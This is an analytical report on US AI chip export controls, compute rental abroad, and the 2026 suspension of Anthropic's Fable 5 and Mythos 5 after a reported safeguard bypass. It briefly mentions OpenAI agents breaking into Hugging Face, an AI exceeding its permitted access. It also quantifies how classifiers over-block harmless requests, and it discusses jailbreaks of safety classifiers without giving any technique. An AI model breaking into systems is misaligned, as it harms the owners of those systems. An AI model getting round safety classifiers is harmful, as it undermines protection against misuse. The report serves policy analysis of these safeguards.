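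Other evidence points the other way. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of public chatbots to pass security assessments, although these focus on politically sensitive content. In December 2024, after two years of chip controls, 17 Chinese companies including DeepSeek signed voluntary safety commitments that covered testing and transparency. Signing takes little effort, so it is better evidence of how the companies want to be seen than of how they use their chips.

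None of this shows that chip controls made Chinese models less safe. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, after the controls began, so it has no earlier record to compare. Its weak safeguards could just as well be due to a small staff, a rush to publish, or laws that focus on political speech. Companies with plenty of chips also neglect warnings, as OpenAI did before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

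The effect on cooperation is also uncertain. An article in the Cairo Review argues that American policy has blocked an international system for AI safety by shutting China out. Yet it also gives a first-hand account of the February 2025 meeting in Paris where China introduced its own network of AI safety organizations, and of a panel on how companies could keep working together without their governments. Controls may have damaged official relations without ending contact between specialists.

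A better test would follow the same companies over time and record what share of their compute and staff went to safety before and after each tightening of the controls. It would also compare them with Chinese companies that kept access to foreign chips through data centres abroad. Few AI companies in either country publish these figures. Until they do, the claim that chip controls make Chinese AI more dangerous rests on plausible mechanisms and on models that depend most on the change in enmity, which nobody has measured.

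## American controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the chips used to train and run the most capable AI models. American officials have defended the controls both as a way to stay ahead of China and as protection against weapons and cyberattacks. The details of the rules give a better idea of which aim they serve than the officials' statements do.

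### Why chips are a chokepoint

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. A rival can copy data, read about algorithms and train its own people, but compute comes from physical chips that very few companies can make. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and three companies supply nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside each processor. Better chips appear every year or two, so developers have to keep buying them.

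Most of this manufacturing happens outside the United States, but the US government can control exports of the products through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American licensing to foreign goods that depend on American technology or software. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need a licence from Washington before it is shipped to Malaysia. Under CoCom, Washington needed its allies' agreement to add an item to the control list. It still wants allies' help in controlling manufacturing equipment. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes exemptions meant to reward countries such as Japan and the Netherlands for adopting similar controls.

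### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The first rules came out on 7 October 2022 and covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* gave their first aim as "Strangle the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries". It also explained that the rules applied to the whole country, not just its army, because China makes its best commercial AI available to the military under a policy called military-civil fusion. American officials therefore had no reliable way to supply commercial users without also supplying the military.

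The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, also gave a military reason for them in a later statement, saying the rules restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for China that had slower links and nearly the same processing power. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that BIS underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips, and that it wrongly treated link speed as a chokepoint, since manufacturers could understate the speed or make it adjustable after the sale.

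BIS revised the rule in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the revision dropped the test of link speed and added a limit on performance density, which is performance relative to chip size. The new limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into something as powerful as a restricted one. The revision also required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going, so that a Chinese company could not buy them through a foreign branch. Exporters now needed licences for more than 40 countries. BIS would normally refuse sales to about half of them, mainly China and others under an American arms embargo, and approve sales to the rest.

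The controls on manufacturing equipment had not stopped China from advancing. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. Smaller numbers mean denser, more advanced circuits. The American rules were supposed to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometres.

### A global rule that nobody enforced

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip export licensing to the whole world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes its main parts. Close allies could buy freely, many other countries could buy up to a national cap, and the most sensitive could expect to be refused licences. Large operators could get a single authorization to build data centres in many countries if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the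 United States and certain allied and partner countries. The rule also controlled exports of the unpublished weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced models.

The Diffusion Rule tied access more closely to a buyer's conduct than the other chip rules did. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), it was meant to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while making chips and models available to those willing to accept certain safety and security measures.

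Exporters never had to comply with the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of it was due to apply. BIS also warned companies in the same announcement that using certain Huawei chips could violate American export controls.

### Reversals over the H20 and H200

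Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fit within the 2023 limits so that it could be sold in China. The Trump administration restricted those sales in April 2025 but agreed that summer to license them, and Nvidia promised the government 15% of the revenue. The payment raised money but did not slow China's AI development or make its AI safer.

The H200 is a much stronger chip. President Trump said on 8 December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China. On 13 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would judge applications to export the H200 and similar chips case by case. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change law on 15 January.

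To get a licence, exporters have to show that the sales don't leave American buyers short, and have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that the applicant must also affirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and that military users and blacklisted companies won't get remote access to them.

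The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that these sales would give China more high-end chips for building frontier models than it could otherwise get. That is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping the technology from a rival. The sales would make more sense as hazard control if officials had found a way to make the chips' use safe, but the conditions on the sales depend heavily on the applicant's word.

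The government has also traded controls for concessions. In November 2025 it suspended, for one year, a rule that extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted ones. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that, in return, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need. The Trump administration evidently valued the rule partly for its use in bargaining.

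### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

Throughout, a Chinese company could still rent chips abroad. The customer sends its data and programs to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and receives the results. For years BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because nobody ships anything to the user. After the H20 restrictions of April 2025, Chinese companies increasingly trained their models this way. Alibaba and ByteDance were among them, and they typically leased space in data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran, according to a Financial Times report summarized in ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*.

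On 16 November 2026, as Trump was about to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim final rule to restrict the practice. It took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre to have a licence if they know that it gives, or will give, more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" to companies based in Macau or any of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

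TPP stands for total processing performance. To find a chip's TPP, multiply the operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast and the result is the same, which is the reason for including bit length. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold is

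12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so the 758th chip passes it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) does the same sum for other chips.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low threshold. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. The new rule therefore affects companies that rent chips for experiments or to serve customers, as well as those training frontier models.

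### Ownership checks, exemptions and gaps

Under the rule, a chip supplier has to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer from an uncovered country that trains models on behalf of a Chinese company. The rule still applies if the work is split among several sites that a network joins into one pool.

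According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips are delivered must get a licence, even if it bought them for another purpose. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an elevated risk of diversion to China. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if their suppliers send monthly reports. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes looser rules for the United Arab Emirates, where BIS presumes it will approve most applications and some named companies need no licence.

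The data-centre licence does not apply to systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as those of online shops, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. This is the only exemption for a type of use, so safety research is not exempt. If a Chinese laboratory rented 800 H100s to test whether its models resist misuse, the chips would count towards the threshold just as if it were using them to train a more powerful model.

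The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) notes that a Chinese company could still rent compute in Virginia, but predicts that the government will address this. The rule also formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The government had dealt with access to finished models separately, in a June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

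BIS may not have had the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to the bureau's earlier advice that renting out compute was not an export. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this authority, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already covered data centres where Chinese companies used more than half the compute, and it tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions about past deals "contestable".

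Enforcement is also uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The Commerce Department still has to carry out the rule.

### How many chips China has

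Evasion of the controls began early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that the Chinese company iFlytek rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, and that another, SenseTime, was accused of buying banned components through intermediaries.

The largest recent case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese customers with compute from data centres in Southeast Asia. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes it as suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. Only some of those chips may have gone to China, and the case is unresolved. It shows how hard it is to tell renting from smuggling, since the same company can sell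 compute legally from Malaysia and, if the suspicions are right, send other chips across the border.

Analysts usually measure China's total compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same processing speed. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total at about 2.8 million by adding up chips that were bought, smuggled, made domestically or accessed remotely. A second team estimated how much compute Chinese models would need and got nearly the same figure. Even so, ChinaTalk was confident in its estimate only to within an order of magnitude.

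*US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, another Washington research group, expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. According to the underlying figures in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), China has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about 1 million of them abroad, and would have 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access now supplies about a fifth of China's AI compute, but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters.

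Chinese factories supply much less computing power than Nvidia. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips from 2026 will provide less than 4% as much computing power as the chips Nvidia ships worldwide that year. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

There is also a dispute about which chips trained the latest Chinese models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. ChinaTalk reports that he found the chips' "fingerprint" in six models. If he is right, the companies must have rented or smuggled the chips. Renting them abroad seemed legal to many lawyers at the time. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy has called the accusation that Moonshot trained on restricted chips in Thailand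 entirely unfounded.

### The case that the controls work

Chinese developers have the talent and money to build excellent models, but many go abroad for American chips, which suggests that they can't get enough good ones at home. The United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts the best Chinese models roughly six months behind the best American ones. The gap is so small partly because of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The Institute for Progress estimates that without distillation, the American advantage in computing power would amount to a lead of about 13 months, roughly half of which distillation closes.

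The new rule seems to have had an effect within weeks. Lin (2026), in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, reports that the rule might delay Zhipu's next model, expected in November, until 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. These are predictions from unnamed people, and Zhipu's model was already late.

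ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could add six months to the American lead in compute if the government enforces it. The lead in models would probably grow by less. As a rough calculation, if a 16-fold advantage in compute, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead in models, each doubling adds 3.25 months. If China lost the third of its best compute that it rents, the American advantage would grow by half, or 0.58 of a doubling, which would add about 1.9 months to the lead in models. But China would need seven or eight months to replace the lost compute at the growth rate the Institute for Progress expects.

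The controls don't account for the whole 16-fold gap. According to figures collected by Heffernan, large American technology companies are spending about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. China would have less compute even under free trade, although its companies would probably spend more if they could buy Nvidia's best chips.

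### The case that the controls speed substitution

Every chip Nvidia can't sell in China is a possible sale for Huawei, which can spend the revenue on developing better chips. Chinese engineers who have to write software for Huawei's chips also make those chips more useful to other customers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 controls as a bet that time and innovation favor the United States, while China tries to replace American technology faster.

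Some evidence supports the critics. Huawei said in 2026 that a chip designed for training would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model in 2027, mainly on Huawei chips. If these plans succeed, the United States will have less to withhold through later controls, and it will have lost a market and the ability to see or influence what China builds.

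But the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so some of this would have happened anyway. Huawei also seems to be limited more by shortages of memory and advanced manufacturing capacity than by a lack of customers. If so, extra orders won't help it much until Chinese suppliers fix those shortages, which the controls on equipment and memory make harder. Most large Chinese companies other than DeepSeek still rely on Nvidia's software for training.

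The two cases are partly about different periods. In 2027 the controls will very likely leave Chinese developers with less compute than they want. Yet under the Institute for Progress forecast, China would still have 6 million H100-equivalents even if the United States cut off all 2.8 million that China is expected to use remotely, compared with 4.6 million from all sources in 2026. There is little evidence either way for the 2030s. The outcome depends on whether Chinese chips improve faster than American ones, and forecasts of how long a determined rival needs to catch up have a poor record.

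### The four tests

The November rule restricts the United States very little. It costs American chip companies sales, but American AI developers can use as many chips as they can afford. OpenAI's agents did not violate any chip control when they broke into Hugging Face.

The rule sorts customers by headquarters and ownership, so it would still apply if Chinese AI became safe. Suppose a Chinese hospital group wants to rent 800 H100s in Portugal to look for tumours in scans, and a careless Portuguese start-up wants to rent the same number to build a hacking agent. The chip supplier needs a licence if the hospital group is the customer but not if the start-up is. BIS would review the hospital group's case individually and might approve it, but it has published no criteria for such cases. Its published criteria for the five added countries concern American security and foreign policy and each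 country's export enforcement, but not how safely the buyer develops AI.

An accident in the United States would not count as a failure of the controls. The monthly reports for the five countries list the buyer, the type and number of chips, their TPP and the date of the sale. They would help BIS find missing chips but would not alert it to a dangerous model.

The pledge for H200 sales is the closest thing to a safe-use clause in force. It rules out chemical and biological weapons, but a company can keep it without testing its models, adding safeguards to them or reporting an accident.

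Success is harder to classify because officials give both kinds of reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by citing the danger that rivals will use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. These harms are serious, but all are deliberate acts by a rival, and the list includes no accidents or harms that an American company might cause. The immediate goal is to make it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models. A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) refers more plainly to "protecting America's semiconductor advantage".

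The controls therefore aim to keep the technology from rivals, partly because it could be misused. This can be justified, because keeping an unusually dangerous rival behind can reduce total harm.

Some supporters of the controls connect the American lead to safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that democracies need as large a lead as possible to have "breathing room" for slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the researcher Zilan Qian recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from any of them. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has instead used the lead to argue against slowing down, saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

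BIS could use the controls to address AI hazards while still keeping chips from rivals. It reviews applications from data centres case by case and could require testing, model safeguards or accident reports as a condition of a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

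## Limits on who may use the most capable AI models

Chip controls limit who can build a powerful AI model, but companies and governments can also limit who may use a finished one. Since April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US Commerce Department have done this with models that are unusually good at finding ways into computer systems. All three acted at least partly out of concern about misuse, which makes these limits a form of hazard control. But the Commerce Department sorted users by nationality, as a government might if it wanted to keep a technology from a rival.

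### Early access for defenders

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company considered the model a danger to the public because it could find flaws in computer code that attackers might exploit. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave it only to selected companies that could use it to repair security holes. According to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), 200 institutions in 15 countries received access.

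The delay before wider release was meant to give these defenders an adaptation buffer, or time to prepare before attackers get similar tools. If the maker of a popular web browser finds a flaw before attackers do, it can release a fix that protects all its users, including those without access to Mythos.

Admitting more partners gets more flaws repaired but creates more places from which access can leak. Suppose that a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that partners fix half of those in their own products within six months. If 50 partners are responsible for 400 of the flaws, they will fix 200. If 200 partners are responsible for 800, they will fix 400. But if each partner has a 0.1% chance per month of losing control of its access, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee, the chance of at least one leak in six months is

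50 partners: 1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%,

200 partners: 1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%.

In September 2026, OpenAI similarly gave only a small group access to the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

Staged release can protect a company's lead as well as prevent misuse, so the company's motive is easier to judge from what it does once it has safeguards against misuse. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, went to the public. A company worried mainly about misuse would do this, although Anthropic also had a commercial reason to sell the model widely.

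Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

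This safety margin also blocks harmless requests. Suppose that users send a million requests about code each day, 200 of them harmful. A narrow margin that blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the others lets 20 harmful ones through and stops about 5,000 harmless ones. A wide margin that blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 3% of the others lets only two through but stops about 30,000 harmless ones. For each additional harmful request it blocks, the wide margin stops about 1,400 more harmless ones, many of them from people trying to make their own software safer.

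### The order of 12 June

A week before the release, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework in which developers offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government several times that Fable 5 was coming on 9 June, and the government did not object.

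On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning.

Accounts of the following hours differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations were about the bypass and the deadline came only at the end.

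At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its central requirement that the company get a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

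### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the administration's account the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's claim that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

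Other officials, most of them unnamed, gave further reasons. One told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to the news site We Got This Covered. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes another, who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours". Officials also complained that Anthropic had not waited for the government to set up a clearinghouse, planned under the executive order, that could have approved the release. They saw no need to restrict other companies' models because they thought none exceeded the level Mythos had reached.

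A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The source did not identify the group or explain how it gained access. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their discussions of the bypass, and that the company already prohibits use from within China.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and exposed only a few known, minor software flaws. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that American and British government testers, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak. It warned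 that if one was enough to recall a model, new releases across the industry would essentially stop. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic later tested the findings on other models. Eight of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside specialists also argued that other models could find similar flaws. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, more than 100 security experts and technology executives made this argument in asking the government to lift the order. One of them, Katie Moussouris, had read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and thought the response was far out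 of proportion to it.

The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was, although the government may have had evidence it did not release. Officials also had to decide before anyone had checked the findings thoroughly. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials feared foreigners could use dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. That argument justifies a pause of a few days more easily than the 18 days the order lasted.

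### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for something the general rules may not restrict. Such letters take effect immediately, without public comment. The department had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The ban on foreign nationals inside the United States relied on the concept of a deemed export. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a company in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a Brazilian engineer, that counts as an export to Brazil, even if she never leaves Texas. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

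Using a model differs from reading a design because the user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the model stretches the word considerably. The export rules do not even treat giving a foreigner object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) as a deemed export, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

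Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Similar advice later complicated the bureau's November 2026 rule on rented chips. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but his restrictions covered users from every country.

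Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the legal basis plausible. The weights are the clearest case, so the department could probably restrict foreign employees who handle them. It might also argue that a particular answer counts as technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled hacking tool. That argument supports a ban on dangerous answers, but not on all foreign use unless the safeguards fail, and whether they work was the point in dispute.

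On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what his evidence was, whether he had tested all models against the same standard, and what would persuade him to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the order ended.

### How the order ended

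On 26 June Lutnick exempted listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had assessed "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. A department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the two weeks of work would keep America "the global leader in AI" while protecting its security.

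OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day. At the government's request, it gave the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company described this as a short-term step.

The government lifted the order on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

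Anthropic said that, for its part, it would let government partners test major new models and their safeguards before broad release, and tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks. It would also provide staff and compute for joint research and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

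Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the June bypass would score low on the first two criteria. A scale like this could give officials a basis for acting against some models and not others, but the companies writing it would also be subject to it, so an outside body would need to check their scores.

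### A nationality rule for a misuse problem

An American can misuse a model as easily as a foreigner can. The table shows how the order as written and the terms that replaced it would each treat four imaginary users of Fable 5.

| User | Order of 12 June, as written | Fable 5 from 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| American criminal in Ohio | Access, with safeguards unchanged | Access, with stronger safeguards |
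| Engineer protecting a hospital network in Leeds | No access without a licence | Access, with some harmless requests blocked |
| Foreign safety researcher at Anthropic in San Francisco | No access without a licence | Access |
| Foreign spy using an American's account | Banned, but hard to detect | Stronger safeguards, whatever name is on the account |

The order would have kept out the engineer and the researcher, who could have helped reduce the danger, but it would not have kept out the criminal. The R Street Institute, an American research group, points out that the order did not stop Americans from sending a model's answers to foreigners. Users can also hide their location. In practice, the order did keep the criminal out, but only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it blocked everyone.

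The suspected Chinese access does not explain the rule well either. A China-linked group that used Mythos would already have evaded Anthropic's ban on use from China, and might have evaded a wider ban too. Nonproliferation could partly explain excluding British and Canadian users, since each additional user could leak access, but the government then let Fable 5 return to users around the world.

The government lifted the order after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised to share information. Neither step depended on China falling further behind, which suggests that the government was mainly trying to control a hazard and used export law because it was quick and available. But concern about the American lead also affected the outcome. In a post quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick said the work on Fable 5 would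 "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

Access to the less restricted model also came to depend partly on nationality. Mythos Preview had gone to defenders in 15 countries, but in June the government approved Mythos 5 only for American organizations at first. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners at home and abroad.

Some critics doubted that security was the only reason for the order. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly welcomed the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, according to *How a warning from Amazon led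 the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Clear criteria published in advance would have made the motive easier to judge.

### The effect on allies

Politicians in allied countries saw the shutdown as a warning about dependence on the United States. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports calls for AI sovereignty from French and Dutch politicians who otherwise agree on little, including Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders.

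Losing Fable 5 probably did little practical damage, since it had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. Losing Mythos 5 mattered more for security. Axios reports that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities, but does not quantify the effect. Many of the politicians had wanted European AI before June, so their statements are weak evidence that the order changed anyone's plans.

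But the order showed that the US government could cut off a friendly country within hours and without explanation. American satellite controls had earlier given European manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts, and AI buyers now have a similar reason to avoid American models. Building a European equivalent of Mythos would take a lot of money and many chips, most of them American designs. A hospital or ministry could protect itself sooner by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, but neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy running on the buyer's own computers.

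### Open-weight models and the length of the delay

The same independence of open-weight models limits any attempt to control hazards by restricting access. As with PGP, anyone who has a copy can make more, so the developer cannot take back a published model. It also cannot monitor how people use the model, add a classifier later or stop users from removing the safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that these models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can practically contain them after publication.

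Restricting the best closed models therefore protects people only until an open model can do the same things. The security experts who opposed the June order said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. If the lag is about six months, as it seems to be for Chinese models generally, reserving Mythos for defenders would give them about six months before anyone with suitable hardware could run a comparable model.

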